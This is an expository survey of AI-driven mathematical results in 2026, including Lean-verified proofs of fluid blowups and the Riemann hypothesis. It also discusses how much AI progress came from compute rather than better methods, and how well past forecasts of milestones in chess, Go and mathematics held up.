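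OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture that month. If a ring-shaped ripple travels inwards, it becomes very high when it reaches the centre, but only for a moment. The conjecture, from 1991, limits how strongly waves can concentrate like this when you average over a period of time. The proof also settles two other well-known questions in every dimension:

- Stein's restriction conjecture, which concerns waves whose frequencies lie on a curved surface
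- the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if a needle fits into it in every direction

Mathematicians had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the discovery of the local smoothing proof to 18 October and the Lean version to 19 October. OpenAI published both on 26 October, so this time it had a computer-checked proof before announcing the result.

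### Navier–Stokes without the force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. This removes the objection to OpenAI's result, because the fluid reaches infinite speed through its own motion. It also shows that statement A is false, a question OpenAI's proof had left open.

With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a proof for the Euler equations without a force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the use of AI in both projects as heavy. Both proofs have Lean versions, and the three mathematicians also wrote a human-readable version of the Euler proof.

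| Equations | Outside force | Who found a blowup | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Yes | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | OpenAI's agents | September 2026 |
| Euler | No | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with AI | November 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes | No | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | November 2026 |

OpenAI's agents had also reported a blowup for the unforced Euler equations in September, as a step towards their Navier–Stokes proof.

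### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized that all the other zeros lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2.

The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate gives about 78,628, or 130 too many. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at a million must be below 550. This limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Many other theorems about primes have also assumed the hypothesis.

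Claude had already failed at the problem in August. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) describes how Anthropic employees asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and, after the first run failed, told it to "believe in yourself". Over a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents and improved a known bound related to the hypothesis. It wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, checked it, while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean proof.

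Alpöge announced the full proof on 20 November. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note with no accompanying paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for instance, how evenly the primes are divided among those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

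This took more than a single prompt. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). An attempt to write the proof out in ordinary mathematics ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

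Nobody could have refereed such a proof by reading it, but Lean users checked it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

- The statement is right. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in number theory had examined its wording.
- The code runs. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same proof file.
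- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

The last point addresses the worry that a very long machine-made proof might exploit an unknown flaw in Lean. The checkers also worked on an exported file, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with them.

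*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked almost 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors.

Most of the length turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also wrote a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Both prove the same theorems. Rubinstein checked the compact version with six kernels in a five-hour run, and all six accepted it.

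A shorter Lean file is still not an explanation, so Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematics with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from one main inequality but does not yet prove that inequality.

A human may also have proved the theorem. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. If the draft is correct, two very different routes to the theorem became public on the same day. Williams wrote on 24 November that mathematicians were still working through the draft.

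### VP and VNP

A proof that VP and VNP are different also appeared in November 2026. Whether they differ had been a central open problem in theoretical computer science since Leslie Valiant introduced the two classes in 1979. The problem concerns which formulas a computer can evaluate with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of many more products, about 2.4 billion billion for a 20 × 20 matrix. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps at this size, but nobody had found a comparable one for the permanent.

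VP contains the formulas, including the determinant, that can be computed in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. Since the classes are different, the permanent cannot be computed in so few steps. The separation of VP and VNP is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but it does not settle that problem, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply.

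### How much computing the results took

OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures for some of this work. The cost column below applies GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens to every row. Willison used the same price to estimate that the 300 billion tokens in OpenAI's whole September effort would have cost $15 million.

| Result | Agents | Time | Output tokens | Cost at that price |
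|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's partial result on the zeta function, August | About 60 | A day and a half | 31 million | About $1,600 |
| Unforced Euler equations, September | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | — | — |
| Forced Navier–Stokes equations, September | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | $6.5 million |

These costs are rough comparisons, not what the companies paid. OpenAI's model was not on sale, and a company can run its own models for less than it charges customers. But the estimate excludes the cost of processing the text the agents read, which may be large when they exchange 2.7 million messages. It also excludes the cost of training the model and of the 170 billion tokens used on other problems in the same effort.

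The Navier–Stokes proof took about 4,200 times as many tokens as Claude's partial result in August. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would be about a hundred years. The true figure is probably lower because OpenAI added agents during the run.

The Riemann proof can't be placed on this scale because the Lean and Mathlib communities and Rubinstein describe the checking in detail but don't say how long Claude worked or how many tokens it used. The length of the Lean code is a poor measure of that effort, since the code shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 within five days.

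The number of prompts is also a poor measure of the computing used, because a single prompt can start one short calculation or a large group of agents that work for days. It is a better measure of how much help people gave, but it leaves out the work of choosing the problem and the earlier mathematics that the model could draw on.

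## How much of the progress came from computing power and how much from better methods?

By the usual estimates, faster computers and better programs contributed about equally to progress in chess. In Go, better methods cut the computing power needed for self-play training about fiftyfold in less than two years. Outsiders can't make the same calculation for the latest language models, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. Even with those figures, an exact split would be partly arbitrary, because a better method makes extra computing power more useful.

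### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The general methods he means are search and learning. With a fixed amount of computing power, researchers can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and over a slightly longer period than a typical project, much more of it becomes available. Methods that can use it then overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

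Chess is one of Sutton's main examples. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use a human understanding of the game, and he recalls that they were dismayed when Deep Blue won through massive search. Later systems fit his lesson too. AlphaZero learned without human games, and OpenAI's o3 beat the hand-designed contest strategy of o1-ioi with a simple rule for choosing which programs to submit.

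The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that people now applied their ingenuity to designing the learning systems. For example, image-recognition networks apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, because their designers knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. The network does not have to learn this from data.

The history of Go supports Brooks on this point. With 200 legal moves in each position, a thousand times more computing power lets an alpha-beta search look only about 2.6 moves further, even with perfect pruning, and the program still can't judge the positions it reaches. Faster computers became useful in Go once Coulom and others had found a search method that could use the extra computing power. Sutton could accept this, since his lesson is about which methods win, not how easy they are to find. The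 disagreement matters more for forecasting, because if progress needs new ideas as well as cheaper chips, a trend in computing power is not enough to predict it.

### New chess programs on old computers

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace compared the gains from better algorithms with the gains from faster hardware in six areas of computing. Algorithms typically contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Grace's evidence was consistent with hardware causing about half of that. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with a similar split.

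The usual way to estimate hardware's share of progress is to run the same program at different speeds. Suppose that doubling the speed adds 50 rating points, that computers double in speed every two years, and that programs gain 50 points a year in total. Hardware then accounts for 25 points a year, and better software for the other 25. Grace warns that the chess estimates are very noisy.

Some of the progress also can't be divided between computing power and methods, even with better data. If each chess position has 35 legal moves, a thousandfold increase in speed lets a plain minimax search look about 1.9 moves further. With perfect alpha-beta pruning, the same increase lets it look about 3.9 moves further. The extra two moves require both the faster computer and the pruning, so they can't be credited to either alone.

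Another approach is to estimate how well a new program would play on an old computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated that Stockfish would match Deep Blue on a 486 personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue itself used 480 custom chips in 1997. Hippke estimated that modern chess software needs about a hundredth of the computing power that older programs need to play equally well, a gain equivalent to ten years of hardware progress.

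By this estimate, home computers in 1994 were fast enough for world-class chess but lacked the program, which programmers at the time would have had trouble developing. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes, many of them worth only a rating point or two, by playing thousands of quick games on volunteers' computers. Some of what counts as better software in these comparisons therefore came from cheap computing.

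### How KataGo made self-play fifty times cheaper

Training AlphaZero took more computing power than most researchers had. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of it for Go, trained on about 2,000 GPUs for around two weeks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (David Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, which surpassed ELF's final version after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. That is about 1.4 years of computation on one GPU, compared with about 74 for ELF.

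Most of Wu's changes got more information out of each game:

- KataGo plays most moves after a quick search and gives only about a quarter of them a full one. The policy learns only from the full searches. The value estimate needs finished games more than it needs careful moves, and this way it gets more of them.
- The network predicts the final score and who will own each point of the board, as well as the winner. A single lost game then provides 361 pieces of feedback on where things went wrong.
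- It also predicts the opponent's next reply.
- The search gives each promising move a minimum number of visits, so that it does not overlook good moves. KataGo then removes the visits that turned out to be unnecessary before the policy learns from the result.
- Parts of the network summarise the whole board, which helps when a distant fight affects the best local move.
- The input includes facts about Go, such as which stones a ladder would capture. AlphaGo Zero had been slow to learn ladders by itself.

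Wu retrained the program in shorter runs, leaving out one part each time. Depending on the part, KataGo needed between 1.25 and 1.65 times as much computing power to reach the same strength. These factors multiply to about nine. The rest of the fiftyfold reduction in computing power probably came from many smaller choices, such as starting with a small, fast network and replacing it with larger ones during training.

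The factor of nine is the product of about 3.6 from techniques that could work in other games and about 2.6 from the two that use knowledge of Go (the ownership and score predictions, and the extra inputs). So human knowledge still saved a good deal of computing two years after AlphaGo Zero. This is consistent with Sutton's view that knowledge helps when computing is scarce. Volunteers have since contributed far more computing to KataGo and made it much stronger, so the saving did not replace large-scale training for long.

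### What ten times more computing buys in Hex

KataGo shows how much computing power a better method can save. Measuring the effect of more computing power requires keeping the method the same. Jones did this with AlphaZero-style programs for Hex, using networks of many sizes and boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

On each board, the programs play almost at random until they have had a minimum amount of training. Their strength then rises by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, until they play perfectly. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, but the rate of improvement stays the same. Jones did not know beforehand whether there would be sudden jumps, and found none.

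A Hex program with twice as much training compute as its opponent wins about two thirds of the games. A simple model gives the same figure. Suppose each player draws random strategies in proportion to its compute, and whoever draws the best one wins. If one player draws two and the other draws one, the first player has the best of the three two times out of three. Jones suggests that Hex, despite its complexity, may work in roughly this way.

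Jones also warns that the smooth curves could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. Neumann and Gros later found similar curves in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). All three games are much simpler than Go. The training method also stayed fixed in each game, so the curves can't predict the effect of a new method, which could reduce the computing power needed to reach every level of strength.

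Jones found that ten times more training can replace about fifteen times as much search. Suppose program A took 1,000 units of computing to train and uses 15 units on each move, while program B took 10,000 to train and uses one unit per move. The two are equally strong, but B uses less computing in total only if it plays enough moves to make up for its extra training.

| Moves played | Total for A | Total for B |
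|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 10,100 |
| 643 | 10,645 | 10,643 |
| 10,000 | 151,000 | 20,000 |

Someone trying to solve one hard problem should usually spend more computing power on search, as OpenAI did when it ran thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes equations. A company that answers questions for a billion people has a stronger reason to spend it on training. The rate at which search can replace training surprised Jones, who had thought search needed much less computing power. The likely explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

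### Strong chess without search

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) moved almost all of the computing for a chess program into training. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers. The program estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without working out how the opponent might reply.

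The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, so the higher figure overstates its strength. It also tended to play aimlessly in completely won positions, where many moves looked equally good, so the researchers let Stockfish finish those games.

The transformer's skill also came from Stockfish. The researchers had Stockfish evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, about 15 billion evaluations in all. At a twentieth of a second each, these would take about 24 years on one processor. The transformer learned to predict the results of Stockfish's searches without repeating them. The experiment shows that a network can store much of what a search would find, but it doesn't show that a program could have learned to play this well without search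 at any stage.

### OpenAI's figures for language models

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that help separate the effect of pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, from that of the reinforcement learning and other training that follow. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes a view close to Sutton's. Pachocki writes that the field's many techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

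Pachocki's measure is log-perplexity, also called the loss. It is a language model's average error per token in predicting unseen text, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, the error is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and if it gives 0.5, the error is 0.69.

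OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At 0.99, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, and at 0.76 it gives 47%.

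OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but the scale doesn't indicate what those abilities would be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. OpenAI linked 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics after the event.

### Better models with the same loss

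The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, except that GPT-4.5, which was larger than its predecessors, had a lower loss. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's loss curve and pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his examples, which use an index that combines many test results into one score.

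| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted code about equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than all three but scored lower than the reasoning models, o1 and o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also predicted code almost equally well, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

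Reinforcement learning and long reasoning use a great deal of computing power, so these gains can't be credited to better methods alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and written reasoning within the same few months, so the effects are hard to tell apart. The new method let companies benefit from computing power that GPT-4o could not have used.

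Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much models improve for reasons other than pretraining. Using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (35–75%, allowing for statistical uncertainty) did not depend on a lower loss. The other half came with a lower loss, which can result from better data and network designs as well as more computing power. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' unreleased or paid models.

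### The fall since February 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

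The figure of seven is uncertain because there were only 13 models, and few of them came after the change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and a loss of 0.91 rises to 0.96 even though the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the loss before 2026 would look flatter than it was, and the later fall would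 look more sudden.

Ord also objects that the test consists of code, and recent models have trained on more code than earlier ones, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov also tested his models on web pages and other material, and the choice of text made little difference to his result. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI may have shifted towards code more than the developers of the models Ivanov tested.

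Even if the loss did start to fall faster, METR found no matching change in two indexes of what the models can do. Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Progress in that skill could have kept the indexes rising while the loss was flat, so they did not change suddenly when the loss began to fall. Techkoll reports that METR presents this only as a possible explanation. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because their loss had continued to fall in earlier years.

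gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the bend in OpenAI's curve. According to this commenter on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a backlog of unused computing at the same time. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from that month as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account, part of the fall was catching up, and the rate since February would not be a good guide to the following years. The gentler bend in Anthropic's curve fits this explanation.

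None of these figures can show how much of the fall came from computing power and how much from better methods, because OpenAI did not publish the training compute for each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute in place of dates. The fall would have come mainly from more compute if each model had used ten times as much as the one before, and entirely from better methods if they had all used the same amount.

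The Chinese technology news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far less. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so most of these Claude models used less than five times as much computing as GPT-4, yet they are far more capable. Better methods must have contributed a large part of that improvement. But McCandlish's figure covers only training, and researchers also need computing for the experiments that lead to better methods.

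## Was the progress sudden, and did forecasters see it coming?

AI programs took about forty years to get from beginners' chess to the level of the world champion, but less than four years to get from the middle of the field to the top in programming contests. A steady gain in skill can turn near-certain defeat into near-certain victory within a few years, so whether the progress counts as sudden depends on whether you measure skill or wins. In 1958 two leading researchers expected a computer chess champion far sooner than one appeared, while many later forecasts put AI's success at Go, the mathematical olympiad and famous open problems years too late.

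### From amateur level to the best humans

| Subject | Amateur level or equivalent | Level with the best humans | Clearly better | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | May 1997 | 2006 | 40 years, then 9 |
| Go | By 1987 | March 2016 | 2017 | At least 29 years, then about 1 |
| Programming contests | February 2022 | September 2025 | 2026 | 3½ years, then about 1 |
| Mathematical olympiad | July 2024 | July 2026 | No higher score exists | 2 years |
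| Open problems | 2025 | May 2026 | Autumn 2026 | About 1 year, then about half a year |

Almost every date in the table can be disputed. The starting date for chess comes from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020), which relies on a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The chart rates a 1957 program at about 800, a beginner's level, but gives no source. The 1997 date rests on one short match. Kasparov had won the previous year's match 4–2 (Internet Chess Club, 2025), and over the two matches he scored 6½ points out of 12 against Deep Blue. By rating, programs overtook people only in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851.

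Grace (2020) concluded in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987, based on informed guesses by the programmer David Fotland. Programs may have reached that level much earlier, since the first one dates from 1968.

The olympiad row starts with DeepMind's silver-medal result, but OpenAI had a prover that solved some formal contest problems in early 2022. Starting the row there would double the interval to about four years. The 2025 scores only just met the cutoff for gold, so the table uses the perfect scores of 2026 as the point of parity.

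Open problems have no rating scale. Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that 2025 was the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". In April 2026 the magazine still reported no single world-beating breakthrough among AI's results. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture.

The intervals get shorter down the table, but the rows start from different levels. The chess and Go rows start at beginner level, while AlphaCode's first results were near the middle of the field. If chess programs improved in a straight line from 1957 to 2006, they reached 1500, an average player's rating, in about 1973. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* places Handtalk, the leading Go program of 1997, at roughly 6 kyu, based on games against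 people. From these middling levels, chess programs took about 24 years to match the best humans, Go programs 19 and programming systems three and a half.

The shortening is therefore real, but most of it is between the board games and the subjects that language models entered. The last three rows are not independent, because much the same models and training methods produced the progress in all of them. Work in those subjects also started late, so AlphaCode's developers had the computers of the 2020s from the beginning, whereas chess programmers began in the 1950s and had to wait for computers to become fast enough.

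Some earlier progress was also fast. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in a standard image-recognition test, compared with over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level in draughts and about 20 to reach a high professional level in StarCraft.

### Did progress jump?

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the extra progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record has been rising by 50 points a year and then rises by 300 in one year, the extra 250 points would have taken five years at the earlier rate, so this is a five-year jump.

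AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates that jump to 2007 and puts it at just over five years. Part of it came from faster test computers, which the Swedish association that runs the rating list introduced at about the same time as a strong new version of Rybka. Ratings also rose a lot on other lists that kept their old hardware, so better software caused some of the jump.

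Chess programs also improved at about the same pace before and after they passed the human level. Based on AI Impacts' figures, they gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558.

Large jumps do happen in other technologies. Of 38 trends that AI Impacts (2015) measured, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. The project mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is lower. Its main list of cases includes chess but not Go, and it has not investigated whether AlphaZero was a jump.

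The size of AlphaGo's jump in Go depends heavily on which earlier trend it is measured against. The strongest programs had stalled at around 5 dan amateur. On computer-go.info's scale, a 9 dan professional such as Lee Sedol is equal to a 9 dan amateur, and each amateur grade is one handicap stone, so AlphaGo gained roughly four stones. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades, so even if the whole gain came at once, it was equal to only four years of progress. But progress had slowed shortly before AlphaGo. If programs had been gaining a quarter of a stone a year, four stones would equal sixteen years of progress, which is above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

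*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) argued just before the match with Lee that AlphaGo's advance was less sudden than it looked. Other programs had already begun to use neural networks. Facebook's darkforest had gained two or three grades within months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan on a Go server in January 2016. AlphaGo also had far more hardware and a team of 15–20 people, while one or two worked on darkforest. It was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs when it ran on 48 processors and a single GPU, but played at professional level with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs.

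Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that AlphaGo contained very little new technology, "yet it broke trends on Go performance" (quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* on Issa Rice's wiki). He takes this to mean that a program with nearly all the necessary ideas may still play far worse than one with all of them.

AlphaGo's networks did make it stronger, but Brundage's figures show that the jump in Go also came from a company putting many more people and processors on the problem than anyone had before. Developers can repeat that in any field where extra computing helps, so an outside observer may see a jump even without a new idea.

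Other critics object to relying on trend lines at all. One argued, in an online discussion of emergent abilities (skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow), that a long straight trend consists of several methods, each of which improves quickly and then levels off. On this view, the trend continues only if someone finds the next method. Go fits this description. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 until Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006. Programmers turned to neural networks in late 2014, after tree search had also stalled.

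Trends can still be useful despite this objection. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go and predicted that programs would surpass people in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. But the trend did not show which method would make this possible, and the prediction would probably have been badly wrong if neural networks had arrived ten years later.

### How the measure changes the answer

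Steady progress on the Elo scale can look abrupt in match results. Suppose a program starts 400 points behind a champion who doesn't improve, and gains 50 points a year. The table ignores draws.

| Year | Rating gap | Expected score per game | Chance of winning a best-of-five match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | 0.7% |
| 4 | −200 | 24% | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 76% | 91% |
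| 16 | +400 | 91% | 99.3% |

The rating rises at the same rate for sixteen years, but most of the change in match results comes between years 4 and 12. Someone who only hears who won the match would notice a sudden change around year 8.

Progress in computer chess can look steady or accelerating, depending on the rating scale. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) compares the Elo scale with an exponential version, in which every 400 extra Elo points multiply a player's rating by ten. On that version, a steady gain of 50 Elo points a year becomes growth of 33% a year, so the same programs seem to improve faster and faster. Progress has to level off on both scales, because no program can play better than perfectly. Research by Ken Regan suggests that a perfect player would have an Elo rating of around 3600.

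Counting solved problems can make progress look even more abrupt. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a system cannot correct its mistakes, so one wrong step ruins the proof. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6% of such proofs. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Real provers can repair mistakes, but the example shows how a falling error rate can look as if a new ability suddenly appeared.

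None of these measures suits every purpose. A mathematician wants to know whether a problem is solved, and a proof that is 99% complete may be worth little. A forecaster wants a measure that rises smoothly, but can use it to predict a date only by also knowing what level the task requires. In chess, forecasters knew that level in advance from the champion's rating, but nobody had a comparable figure for the Riemann hypothesis.

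### Forecasts about chess and Go

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years after the prediction.

Some experts thought success at Go was a decade away, but others expected it sooner. In the best-known forecast, Rémi Coulom, who had introduced Monte Carlo tree search, told Wired in 2014 that programs might need another ten years to beat the best players. AlphaGo did it in two. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts at the time. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led work on a nearly perfect program for one form of poker, predicted that it would take five years at most. About a year before AlphaGo's first victory, experts on game programs also agreed at a meeting that a concerted effort by Google or another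 company could speed up progress.

### The bet on olympiad gold

Experts also expected progress in mathematics to come later than it did. In a 2016 survey that AI Impacts helped to run, the median forecast from machine-learning researchers was that AI would match the best contestants in the Putnam competition around 2050. AI provers solved all 12 problems of the 2025 contest. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* collected forecasts from 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. On the questions resolved by mid-2025, both groups had underestimated AI progress, and neither was more accurate overall.

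Some recent forecasts were too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes predictions that models would score close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the end of 2025. The best score was nearer 80%.

The most discussed forecast about the olympiad came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly gradual AI progress, and Yudkowsky, who expects sharper jumps. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in one of the years 2022 to 2025. He recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%, and later treated it as exactly 16%.

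One common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if AI wins gold | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.92² = 0.85 | 0.08² = 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.84² = 0.71 | 0.16² = 0.026 |

Two language models reached the gold standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better. But both forecasts scored much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. An early online market on the same question stood at 40%, which would have scored 0.36. One trader had bet it down from 58%, so the price is weak evidence of what the crowd believed.

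Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, a likelihood ratio of 16/8 = 2. A reader who trusted the two equally beforehand would now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight and Christiano one third. A reader who had trusted Christiano three times as much would still trust him one and a half times as much. Christiano thought this update could be too large, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

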